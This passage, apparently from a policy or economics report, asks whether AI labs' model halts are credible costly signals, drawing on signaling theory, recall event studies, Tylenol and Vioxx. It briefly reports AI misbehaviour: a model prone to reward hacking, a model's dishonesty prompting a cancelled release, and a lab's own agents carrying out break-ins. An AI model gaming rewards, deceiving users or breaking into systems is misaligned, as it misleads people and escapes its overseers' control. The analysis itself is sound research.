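One of Ding's results applies to B. If a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to bear the cost shows that the warning makes an accident less likely on balance. That conclusion no longer follows if the lab also earns publicity or a subsidy. The same is true of halts. If B is zero, a lab halts only if L exceeds P, so the halt shows that the lab expected the danger to cost more than the model would earn.

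The most convincing halt is one that brings the lab no credit. Anthropic's rollback in February and its freeze in April come close, since the company told nobody for months. But Anthropic gave up little with the rollback, and because a model prone to reward hacking is also a poor product, ordinary quality control could explain the decision.

### Danger, disappointment or publicity

The model so far leaves out a lab that halts because its product is poor and cites safety to save face. Outsiders usually have to weigh at least three explanations for a halt. For Mythos, Anthropic cited danger, Pouladian cited a commercial constraint, and Altman, according to Ding, called the presentation "fear-based marketing."

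Bayes' rule shows how far a halt should shift an observer's opinion. In an example with invented figures, 100 models are close to release, of which 10 are dangerous, 30 are disappointing and 60 are sound. Labs halt 80% of the dangerous models, 20% of the disappointing ones (with safety as the excuse) and 10% of the sound ones (for publicity). The right-hand columns count only halts that cancel an announced launch. Half of the halts of dangerous and disappointing models do so, but only a tenth of the publicity halts do, because this is an expensive way to attract attention.

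| True state of the model | Models | Halts citing safety | Share of halts | Halts of announced launches | Share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 8 | 40% | 4 | 53% |
| Disappointing | 30 | 6 | 30% | 3 | 39% |
| Sound | 60 | 6 | 30% | 0.6 | 8% |

A halt raises the probability of danger from 10% to 40%, so an observer should take the danger seriously but still think another explanation is more likely. If the lab gives up an announced launch, publicity becomes an unlikely motive, but the chance that the product was merely disappointing rises from 30% to 39%. A cancelled launch looks expensive to outsiders, but a lab with a poor model loses little by cancelling, and outsiders cannot see how poor the model was.

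An independent test can make a halt believable where the visible cost of halting cannot. Suppose outside testers report a danger in 90% of dangerous models and in 10% of the others. If they report one after the lab has cancelled an announced launch, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 53% to 91%.

There was no such test for GPT-6.1 Astra. The dishonesty that Jain described is both a safety problem and a reason not to buy a programming tool, so OpenAI could have cancelled the release out of caution, for commercial reasons, or both.

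### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists have studied the same problem in threats and promises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to make them credible. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever it does next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that carries no penalty if it keeps its word but angers its citizens if it backs down.

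In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The finding about bluffing depends on modelling the two methods separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation does both at once, because troops cost money and also improve the chances of winning. When he includes both effects in one model, bluffing becomes possible.

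A halt is mostly a sunk cost. Once a lab has lost a month of sales, the loss is the same whether it handles its next model carefully or recklessly. The halt is evidence of what the lab was willing to give up that time, but it doesn't limit what the lab does later. Amodei committed himself a little when he named January as the earliest date for pre-training, since an earlier start would have embarrassed him. OpenAI's statement in September that it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards commits the company less, because OpenAI alone decides when it is confident.

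Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's pair of signaling mechanisms is incomplete. A sender can incur costs now or later, and those costs may or may not depend on its later conduct, which makes four combinations. The examples in this table apply his scheme to AI labs.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
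| Sunk | Now | No | Training that a lab throws away |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the lab pays only if it breaks its word | A public date before which training will not resume |
| Instalment | Later | No | Future rent on computers that a lab has committed to leave idle |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the lab recovers some of it by keeping its word | Monitoring equipment that pays off only if the lab keeps using it |

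Quek then tested all four in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a free statement only if they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge companies in the same way, a two-week pause may convince them no more than a press release would, while visible spending on safeguards may help even if the amount is small.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), on how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, raises a harder objection to sunk costs. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to become dominant, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. They add that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or its power, so a signal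 that was honest when sent may be worthless later.

Among labs, B may be largest for one that plans to race ahead once regulators relax, because it has more use for a reputation for care than a lab that intends to go slowly anyway. The argument is weaker for labs than for states, because no lab can confidently expect a prize as large as lasting dominance over other countries. But a lab's incentives change when it lists its shares or replaces its managers, so a halt made before then is a poor guide to its later conduct.

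### What recall models add

Economists have studied recalls together with legal liability since at least Welling's *A Theory of Voluntary Recalls and Product Liability* (1990). Liability matters because L includes only the harm the firm expects to pay for.

Marino (1997), in *A Model of Product Recalls with Asymmetric Information*, assumes that courts make firms pay for only part of the harm they cause, and that a firm knows more than the regulator about how safely it can produce. The regulator designs a recall procedure to make up for the weak liability. Recalls in this model are compulsory, so they aren't evidence of a firm's good intentions, but the same weak liability can lead a lab to release a model it would hold back if it had to pay for all the harm. Suppose a dangerous model would do 8 units of harm and the lab expects to pay for only 3. With P = 10 and B = 4, halting is worth 4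 and releasing is worth 7, so the lab releases the model. If it had to pay for all 8 units, releasing would be worth only 2 and the lab would halt.

Stricter liability does not always produce more recalls. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) compares legal rules for the period after a recall. If the firm remains liable for goods that customers keep, it may recall too rarely or pay customers too little to return them. If the recall ends its liability, more customers return the product, which can make a recall less attractive to the firm. Hua finds that ending liability may or may not lead to more recalls. A firm may also delay a recall because it fears alerting people the product has already injured, who could then sue.

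AI labs avoid part of this problem because they can switch off a model that runs on their own computers without asking customers to return anything. But they still have an incentive to stop too briefly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that gives defenders access to a new model before its general release so that they can repair their systems. Because the lab weighs its own cost of delay against the defenders' benefit, it may choose a shorter delay than would be best for society.

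A reward for caution can correct this if it isn't too large. In the example where the lab bears only 3 of the 8 units of harm, raising the reward B from 4 to 8 makes it halt, since 8 + 3 exceeds 10, and a lab with a safe model still has no reason to imitate it. At B = 12, both labs would halt. Ding similarly finds that when a lab's own stake in avoiding an accident is small, a modest reward for reporting warnings lowers the risk, but too large a reward raises it.

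### Was the delay of Claude a costly signal?

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to an AI lab comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, sorts AI commitments into the same four kinds of cost. For example, public promises to test models count as tying hands, and investment in test facilities counts as a sunk cost.

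One of their cases is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. They argue that Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by waiting until another company had released a similar product, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They class the lost revenue as an instalment cost and believe Anthropic accepted it to encourage responsible conduct across the industry.

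Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the paper. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report, says he reprimanded her in an email and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The dispute contributed to the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. His complaint was about the damage to OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's delay was a genuine signal. It does suggest that B is real, since he evidently thought that looking less careful than a rival could hurt a company under investigation.

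The instalment label fits badly because in Quek's scheme the sender will bear an instalment cost whatever happens, but Anthropic could have ended its losses on any day by releasing Claude. For anyone who heard of the delay after the release, the lost revenue was already a sunk cost. CSET's general definition causes a similar difficulty because it describes costly signals as acts for which the sender pays "if they back down," which covers tied hands but leaves out costs the sender bears regardless.

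It is also unclear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, so the P that Anthropic expected may have been far smaller than the one observers calculated afterwards. CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread signals if they lack context.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a rush, and it released Claude once a competitor had started one. That fits a company that did not want to go first. Even if the delay was expensive, it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a model it considered dangerous while its rivals were selling theirs.

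## Do shareholders reward firms that recall a product before they must?

Investors usually mark down a company's shares when it recalls a product, so any reward for acting early is normally a smaller loss. Studies have compared proactive recalls, which a company makes before reported injuries or official pressure force it to act, with passive recalls, which it makes only afterwards. The results conflict. American investors appear to have punished proactive recalls of consumer goods more than passive ones, but a study of Chinese companies and some studies of cars suggest the opposite.

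### The dispute over car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied car and drug recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. According to *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2013), their car sample covered 116 recalls from 1967 to 1981, and the carmakers' shares had an abnormal return of −0.81% around the announcement. In major car recalls, the company's market value fell by nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that the stock market strongly discourages carmakers from selling dangerous vehicles.

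A penalty of that size could also discourage companies from disclosing defects. Investors impose it when the company announces a recall, not when it builds the defective car, so a manager can avoid it by making safer cars or by keeping quiet about defects.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) published a re-examination under the same title. They corrected what they considered errors of method, reclassified the recalls and reanalysed those from 1975 to 1981. They found "little evidence" that a recall significantly affected the recalling company's shares, according to Zhao and colleagues.

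Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, repeated the analysis with somewhat different data and a simpler method, comparing a share's return with its own average instead of the market's movement. They found a similar loss over two days but almost none over ten. Most of the loss came from two short periods, 1973–74 and 1976–77, and from one company, Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s. A healthy carmaker could reasonably have concluded that the average loss did not apply to it.

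The loss's disappearance after ten days is weaker evidence of a recovery than it seems, because unrelated news adds noise every day and could hide a permanent loss. Suppose a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2% and a recall permanently lowers the price by 0.8%. Across 116 independent recalls, the test statistic would be about 3 over two days, well above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but only about 1.4 over ten days.

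Marcus and Bromiley also doubted that managers learn much from share prices, because managers tend to remember single events rather than averages. Ford's financial officer, for example, recalled that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it of negligence over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. A manager who generalises from a few such days could easily conclude that investors do not care about safety, or that they reward firms for neglecting it.

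Later studies also suggest that there is a loss, but that it is usually small. Barber and Darrough (1996) found a significantly negative reaction to car recalls. In more recent studies that Astvansh and colleagues review, the average loss ranges from 0.22% (612 recalls from 2009 to 2019) to 0.89% (105 recalls by six large carmakers from 2005 to 2012).

### Early recalls of consumer products

The best-known evidence that shareholders lose more when a company recalls a product early comes from Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* They studied 153 American recalls of general consumer goods from 1996 to 2007. They classed a recall as proactive if the company announced it before any report of a safety incident, and passive if at least one report came first.

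Astvansh and colleagues report that, relative to their expected return, a company's shares lost 0.59% on average on the day of a proactive recall and gained 0.10% on the day of a passive one. The gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a company worth $10 billion, the gap of about 0.7 percentage points is roughly $70 million. Zhao and colleagues describe the same study as covering only 24 proactive and 65 passive recalls, and they put the gain for passive recalls at 0.38%, which would widen the gap to nearly one percentage point. Both accounts put the loss from a proactive recall at about 0.6%.

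Chen, Ganesan and Liu attributed the gap to what investors infer from an early recall. A recall is expensive, and a company that has had no complaints could wait. If it recalls the product anyway, investors may conclude that its managers expect heavy losses from a serious hazard.

Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite inference, in which investors treat an early recall as a sign that the defect is small. A company with a minor defect in a few products can afford to fix them, so it has little reason to hide the problem. If the defect is serious and widespread, the company may be unable to repair everything at a profit, so it delays until a regulator forces it to act. Neither inference is irrational, and which one is right depends on which kinds of company recall early.

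One of Chen, Ganesan and Liu's results counts against their explanation. Shares did better when the recalled product was more hazardous. If investors sold because an early recall made them suspect a severe hazard, a hazard described in the recall notice should have lowered the price too. The number of units recalled made no difference to how shares did.

The gap may instead reflect how much investors already knew. Suppose a defect will eventually cost each of two companies 3% of its value. One recalls its product before any injury, and its shares fall 3% that day. The other waits until injury reports have lowered its share price by 2.5%, so its recall lowers the price by only another 0.5%. Comparing announcement days would make the early recall look six times as costly, although both companies lost 3%. Chen, Ganesan and Liu measured the return on a single day, so their figures would exclude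 any loss that came with the injury reports.

A later, partly similar study by Liu, Liu, Luo and Wang (2023) points in the same direction as theirs. It examined 380 recalls by 134 listed American companies from 2001 to 2014. Companies with a chief marketing officer recalled products sooner and after fewer harmful incidents, but their shareholders reacted more harshly. The harsher reaction could mean that investors dislike early recalls, that companies with such an officer have more valuable brands to damage, or that their recalls came as more of a surprise.

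### Chinese and worldwide samples

Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in China. They collected all 42 recalls they could find from 2002 to March 2011 by companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They counted a company as proactive only if it discovered the defect itself and acted before any complaint, incident or government order.

The companies' abnormal returns averaged −2.52% over the announcement day and the day after, a far larger loss than in most American studies. To compare proactive and passive recalls, Zhao and colleagues divided each company's abnormal return by the normal day-to-day variability of its shares. On the day after the announcement, the 19 proactive recalls averaged −0.45 on this scale and the 23 passive ones −1.10, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

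The comparison is largely between industries. All 19 proactive recalls were of cars, while 22 of the 23 passive recalls were of drugs, food or electronics. With only one passive car recall, Zhao and colleagues could not compare the two strategies within an industry.

Food recalls had a particularly large effect on the results. The six food recalls averaged −1.87 and included a 2008 recall of milk products containing melamine, a potentially lethal industrial chemical. Without food, the passive average would be about −0.83 and the gap between the strategies would shrink by about two-fifths. Drug recalls, all of them passive, averaged −0.62, close to the figure for proactive car recalls. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, which covers 29 Chinese recalls from 2002 to 2008, also found the harshest reactions to food recalls and milder ones to car recalls.

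A larger and more varied sample leaves the question open. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) examined 296 recalls from around the world that the Wall Street Journal reported between 2005 and 2014. The companies' shares lost an average of 1.87% over three days, or about $363 million per company. The median loss was only 0.22%, so a few very large losses account for much of the average.

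Bernon and colleagues could classify 234 of the recalls as proactive or passive. The average loss was 1.1% for the 98 proactive recalls and 2.5% for the 136 passive ones. They found no significant difference between the strategies because returns varied so much within each group. Based on the standard deviations they report, the true advantage of a proactive recall could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +3.4 percentage points, so shareholders may reward early action substantially or not at all.

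They suggest that proactive recalls produce a wider mix of gains and losses, while investors punish passive recalls more consistently. Their figures do not support this, since returns varied less after proactive recalls (standard deviation 6.8%) than after passive ones (9.1%).

The severity of the hazard made a much bigger difference. Defects that could kill or seriously injure someone led to an average loss of 6.7%, compared with 1.1% for those that could cause minor or temporary harm and 0.5% for those unlikely to endanger health. Drug companies, whose recalls often involved the most dangerous defects, lost 4.6% on average, while carmakers lost 0.8%.

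### Voluntary recalls and long-run value

A loss over a few days may not reflect shareholders' final judgement. In *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017) studied 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 over short and long periods. For the long periods, they used calendar-time portfolios, a method that tracks an imaginary portfolio holding each company's shares for a set time after its recall and tests whether it earns less than its risk would predict.

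The carmakers' shares lost an average of 0.69% over the five days around a recall. Astvansh and colleagues report that it made no difference in that window whether the company initiated the recall or the regulator influenced it. In the long run, larger recalls continued to depress returns, but less if they were voluntary. Texas A&M University's *Crisis Management Strategies And The Long-Term Effects Of Product Recalls* (2017) describes the short-run effects as contrary to the long-run ones, which overstates the contrast if initiation had no measurable short-run effect.

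Spending on brand advertising made the immediate loss worse but reduced the lasting one, while spending on ads for discounts and special offers did the reverse. In the long run, shareholders also lost less when a company repaired a larger share of the recalled vehicles.

Customers' reactions may explain part of the delayed benefit. Souiden and Pons (2009) surveyed 573 visitors to car websites and found that voluntary recalls improved a manufacturer's image, its customers' loyalty and their intention to buy, while recalls that the manufacturer contested damaged all three. If customers act on these intentions, the company benefits over the following years as they replace their cars. Investors could in principle foresee this on the first day, but they may not know how customers will respond until sales figures arrive.

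The long-run result does not prove that recalling voluntarily causes the better returns. Carmakers that find their own defects probably have better engineers and quality control, which would raise profits anyway. Liu and colleagues allowed for reliability, past recalls, press coverage and many other differences between companies, but good management is hard to measure. The 280 recalls also came at a rate of roughly two a month over about eleven years, so the aftermath of one overlaps with that of the next. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary of the study for managers, concludes that firms should "do the right thing." That may be good advice, but one study of one industry is weak evidence that following it raises returns.

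### Why the findings conflict

Researchers have used "early" and "voluntary" for different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Recalls | What counts as early or voluntary | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ganesan and Liu | 153 consumer goods, US | Before any reported incident | Announcement day | Early recalls lost 0.7 points more |
| Zhao and colleagues | 42 of all kinds, China | Company found the defect and acted before any complaint, incident or order | Day after announcement | Early recalls lost less |
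| Bernon and colleagues | 296 of all kinds, worldwide | Company acted before incidents or complaints | Three days | Early recalls lost 1.4 points less, not significant |
| Gao and colleagues | 105 cars, US | Manufacturer, not regulator, initiated it | Two days | Voluntary recalls lost less |
| Liu, Shankar and Yun | 280 cars, US | Regulator did not influence it | Five days | No difference |
| Liu, Shankar and Yun | The same 280 | Regulator did not influence it | Long run | Voluntary recalls lost less |

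A recall can be voluntary and still be late. If a carmaker recalls a car after ten people report brake failures but before the regulator intervenes, Liu, Shankar and Yun would class the recall as voluntary, while Chen, Ganesan and Liu would class it as passive. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 was likewise voluntary but passive, because it followed a security incident. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a proactive recall.

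Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because studies of nearly the same question also reach different results. Davidson and Worrell (1992) examined 133 American recalls of products other than cars and found that government-ordered recalls cost shareholders more than voluntary ones. Gao and colleagues (2015) found the same for cars. But Rupp (2001) studied American car recalls from 1973 to 1998 and found no greater loss from government-initiated recalls.

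Much of the apparent advantage of recalling early could come from differences in how severe the defects are. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert and colleagues, 2017) covers 381 investigations of car defects by the American regulator, 201 of which led to recalls. Carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems, according to Astvansh and colleagues. Brands with a reputation for reliability moved faster, and severity delayed them less. Late recalls therefore tend to involve worse defects, so investors who appear to be punishing the delay may be reacting to the defect.

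A modest difference in defect severity would be enough to explain the whole 1.4-point gap in average returns between the two recall strategies. Bernon and colleagues compared those averages without adjusting for severity or industry. In their sample, the most dangerous defects cost shareholders about 6.2 percentage points more than the least dangerous ones. Severity alone would therefore account for the gap if the share of the most dangerous defects were 23 points higher among passive recalls and the share of the least dangerous were 23 points lower.

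Size similarly complicates comparisons of voluntary and forced recalls, since the recalls that NHTSA influences tend to be much larger than the rest. Gao and colleagues adjusted for the number of vehicles, but forced recalls probably also differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as how long the company resisted.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu found that late recalls looked better than early ones, which severity cannot explain because it would make late recalls look worse. The most plausible explanation is still that investors had already heard bad news before the late recalls. If so, they should react less to a recall that follows a long official investigation, because they have had time to prepare. Astvansh and Eshghi (2023) found the opposite in their 612 car recalls, where longer investigations went with larger losses. But investigators may take longer over complicated and expensive defects,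 and many investors may ignore an investigation until it ends in a recall. A direct test would compare a company's total loss from the first reported injury to the end of the recall with the total loss of a company that acted before any injury.

National institutions probably matter too. American consumers see recalls constantly, many of them for trivial faults. China set up its first recall system, for cars, in 2004 and extended recalls to food, drugs, toys and electronics only in 2007. Zhao and colleagues argue that Chinese investors therefore assumed any recall meant serious trouble, and gave credit to companies that acted before anyone became ill or injured. This could explain the large average loss in China. It explains the gap between strategies less convincingly, because that gap is nearly impossible to separate from the difference between cars and other products.

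The evidence does not establish that shareholders generally reward or penalize early recalls. Evidence for a penalty comes mainly from announcement-day returns, which leave out earlier losses. Rewards look more consistent over longer periods, but the companies that receive them may simply be better run or have products with milder defects.

### How the announcement affects the loss

The way a company makes a recall can affect how shareholders react. Pupovac, Carrillat and Michayluk (2021) studied 378 large recalls by Ford, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Toyota between 2006 and 2017. Some companies announced all the affected vehicles at once, while others split them among several recalls. Astvansh and colleagues report that shareholders reacted more harshly to the split recalls. Investors who have seen one announcement grow into several may expect more. OpenAI also disclosed its halts in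 the summer of 2026 in stages, although it was responding to new events as well as revealing old ones.

Germann, Grewal, Ross and Srivastava (2014) found in 55 car recalls that customers' commitment to a brand made investors react less negatively to minor defects and more negatively to severe ones. A reputation for care may have the same effect for any company that markets itself on safety, since a serious fault contradicts what customers thought they were paying for.

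What a company does after a recall also matters. Noack, Miller and Smith (2019) followed 197 recalls by 168 American companies for 60 days. Heavy press coverage and a sharp initial fall in share price were both associated with poorer returns over that period, but the initial fall did less lasting damage to companies that soon began socially responsible activities and continued them. Hsu and Lawrence (2016) studied 94 recalls of drugs, food, appliances and toys, and found that online discussion made the immediate loss worse but that companies that joined the discussion lost less. Neither study shows whether the company had become safer, and a firm could probably get part of the benefit through good public relations.

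### Do voluntary recalls lead to safer products?

Share prices reflect what investors believe about a recall. To learn whether investors are right, researchers have to track later injuries and recalls involving the company's products. These should decline if voluntary recalls are a sign of a careful company.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 car brands between 1995 and 2011. When the number of vehicles a brand recalled rose relative to the number it had sold the year before, injuries and recalls tended to fall the next year, partly because the brand's cars became more reliable. Carmakers appear to learn from their recalls.

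Some of the decline may have nothing to do with learning. A brand that has an unusually bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next, so recalls would tend to fall after a rise even at a company that learned nothing. Because reliability also improved, this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers' voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce later involuntary recalls. They attributed this partly to companies learning less deeply when forced to act, since managers may then concentrate on satisfying the regulator instead of finding the cause of the defect.

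Their finding is the best support for treating a voluntary recall as a sign of genuine care, but using involuntary recalls to measure safety partly favours that result. Once a company has recalled a defective car on its own, the regulator no longer needs to force a recall for the same defect, so voluntary recalls could reduce involuntary ones without making any new car safer. Kalaignanam and colleagues counted injuries, which are a better measure of safety, but they combined voluntary and involuntary recalls.

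## What happened to drug makers that withdrew a drug or stopped a trial?

A carmaker can usually repair a recalled car, but a drug company that finds a serious danger in a drug may have to abandon it permanently, sometimes before selling any. The makers of Tylenol and Vioxx both withdrew their drugs without a regulator's order, but ended up with very different reputations. Stopping a drug trial more closely resembles halting an unreleased model, although outsiders check drug trials in ways that they mostly don't check AI labs.

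### Tylenol, 1982

In the autumn of 1982, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago, and seven people died. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) reports that Tylenol had 35% of the American painkiller market and contributed about 7% of sales but 15% to 20% of profits at its maker, Johnson & Johnson.

Johnson & Johnson pulled some 31 million bottles of Tylenol, with a retail value of over $100 million, from shops across the country, according to Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024). The company acted against official advice. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reports that the FDA feared a recall would spread panic, while the FBI argued that it would show potential terrorists they could cripple a huge company.

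Few recalls are as clearly voluntary as Tylenol's, but its maker gave up less than the retail value of the recalled bottles suggests, because many of them would have gone unsold anyway. Tylenol's market share fell to 7% after the deaths, and most of its users told pollsters they would probably never go back to the capsules.

The Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson $50 million after tax. Within about ten weeks, the company began selling the capsules again in triple-sealed packages. It gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, and its sales staff made a million calls on doctors and pharmacists. A year after the poisonings, Tylenol's market share had recovered to nearly 29%. Time put the market at $1.2 billion, so the initial fall in share was equivalent to about $336 million of sales a year, and the remaining gap to about $72 million.

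In *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, an event study of the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, Mitchell (1989) found that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs. Jarrell and Peltzman had found the same pattern for recalled drugs and cars. Mitchell attributes the excess loss to brand damage. On this theory, customers pay extra for a name they trust, and the company loses that extra income if they stop trusting it.

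Maloney, one of Mitchell's co-authors, adds in the lecture notes *Brand Names* (1999) that the advertising needed to win customers back cost about as much as shareholders had lost. Investors may therefore have judged the cost of recovery fairly well. *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002) reworks Mitchell's estimate using other evidence, such as changes in income and the cost of building the brand, and argues that this approach tends to measure brand damage more accurately.

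None of this separates investors' reaction to the recall from their reaction to the deaths. The deaths became public days before the nationwide recall, and sales would have collapsed even without the recall. A fair test would compare Johnson & Johnson with a similar company that left its poisoned brand on the shelves.

Mitchell examined later poisonings of painkillers and found significant losses only when someone poisoned Tylenol again in 1986. He attributes this to Tylenol's strength as the leading brand, which had more reputation to lose than the others. The second attack also showed that sealed packages had not ended the danger, which could have alarmed investors on its own.

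The Tylenol recall is an imperfect comparison for a lab's halt because an outsider poisoned the product. Johnson & Johnson had no defect to hide and could recall the capsules without admitting fault. Investors can care a great deal about fault. Maloney reports that an airline's shares typically fall about 2% relative to the market after a crash. He and Mitchell found larger falls when the airline was to blame, and little or no reaction when it was not. Johnson & Johnson still lost heavily, probably because customers feared capsules that a stranger could open, but being blameless must have made its recovery easier.

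The closest AI parallel would be a lab that withdraws a model because criminals are misusing it. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by its own agents, so the company could not expect the same sympathy.

### Vioxx, 2004

On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx worldwide because of an increased risk to the heart and circulation. The drug had sales of about $2.5 billion a year. Zhang (2006), in a dissertation on drug withdrawals, calls this a spectacular product failure but not a unique one, because by the FDA's count companies had withdrawn 14 prescription drugs from the American market since 1996.

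The evidence came from Merck's own trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients who took it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those who took a placebo, and the trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial. The FDA had not ordered a withdrawal, and Merck said it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. This was plausible, since a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 the following February that Vioxx could return to the market.

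Merck's shares fell 27% in a day, from about $45 to $33, cutting the company's value by roughly $27 billion. Even if every dollar of Vioxx sales had been profit, the drug would have taken almost eleven years to earn that much. Investors were evidently also expecting lawsuits, or had lowered their opinion of Merck's other business.

In 2000, four years before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a trial of about 8,000 patients found four to five times as many heart attacks among those taking the drug as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right or Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks. Merck kept promoting Vioxx, and the label did not include the heart attack findings until 2002.

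Judged by the 2004 trial alone, Merck had given up one of its best-selling products within days of learning of a danger, but anyone who also knew about the 2000 trial could conclude that the company had waited until the evidence was undeniable. In November 2004, the press reported on internal emails suggesting that Merck staff had worried about the heart risk years before, and the shares fell almost another 10% in a day. Vioxx was already off the market, so this second fall could not reflect lost sales of the drug. Investors probably expected juries to treat Merck more harshly.

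In the model of a costly halt, the 2004 results raised L, the loss a company expects if it keeps selling, because every further month of sales would have brought more injuries and stronger lawsuits. A purely self-interested company might well have withdrawn Vioxx too, so while the withdrawal was good evidence that the drug was dangerous, it was weak evidence that Merck acted out of conscience.

In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx, but an appeals court later overturned the award. Merck agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour over its promotion of the drug. The 2007 settlement was less than a fifth of the market value Merck lost on the day of the withdrawal, and by then its shares were trading above their price before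 the withdrawal. The initial fall may have been an overreaction, but shareholders also lost the profits from Vioxx, and much of the later recovery came from new products.

A lab that halts a model could face a similar reassessment. A lawsuit or an investigation can uncover test results, internal messages and monitoring logs that show when staff first saw a problem, and a halt that seemed prompt may then seem late.

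### What larger samples show

Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors*, studied withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. Shareholders suffered significant losses both when reports of harmful reactions appeared and when the company withdrew the drug. This supports the suspicion that late recalls of consumer goods appear to cost shareholders little on the day of the recall partly because investors have already reacted to the injuries.

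Ahmed and colleagues also found smaller losses when several companies withdrew the same type of drug. Investors may blame a company less if the danger lies in a whole class of products, or they may have seen the withdrawal coming after the first company acted. Losses were smaller, too, when patients had substitutes for the drug, possibly because a drug with close competitors earns its maker less.

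A regulator's warning can lower a company's value even when the drug stays on sale. Research quoted in Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* found that shares of companies whose drugs received an FDA advisory fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five. The companies also promoted the drugs less to doctors over the following six months. Since the drugs were still available, investors probably react to a withdrawal partly because of what it reveals about the danger, as well as the lost sales. The difference between 3% and 11% also shows how much the result can depend on the number of days measured.

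Some of the loss may come from investors expecting stricter laws. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, examined recalls made shortly before the United States tightened its drug law in 1962. Announcements of dangerous side effects lowered the share prices of the drugs' makers and of the industry as a whole.

Dranove and Olsen tested several explanations for the wider fall, and their results leave the prospect of stricter American regulation as the most likely cause. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, which made development slower and more expensive. Sales of other drugs didn't drop, so doctors and patients had apparently not lost faith in medicines generally. Nor did investors apparently conclude that making drugs was riskier everywhere, because European companies with little American business didn't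 suffer.

A lab's announcement that its model is dangerous could likewise lead investors to expect new rules. That expectation might lower the lab's share price even if investors admire the halt and think the model was worth little.

### Stopping before a drug reaches the market

In the result most relevant to unreleased models, Ahmed and colleagues found that companies lost more when they withdrew a drug during advanced clinical trials than when they withdrew one already on sale. A company that abandons a drug late in testing has paid for most of the research and will collect none of the sales. A company that withdraws an established drug has already earned part of its profit, and earlier reports of side effects may have lowered its share price.

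Company size probably contributes too. Ahmed and colleagues found that losses were larger for companies with a lower market value. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion if it reached the market, and investors think that has a 60% chance of happening. Abandoning the drug destroys $600 million of expected value, which is 75% of the value of an $800 million company but 0.3% of the value of a $200 billion one. Small companies often have a single drug in late trials and nothing on sale, so comparing average percentage losses could make stopped trials look worse than withdrawals even if the typical dollar loss were the same.

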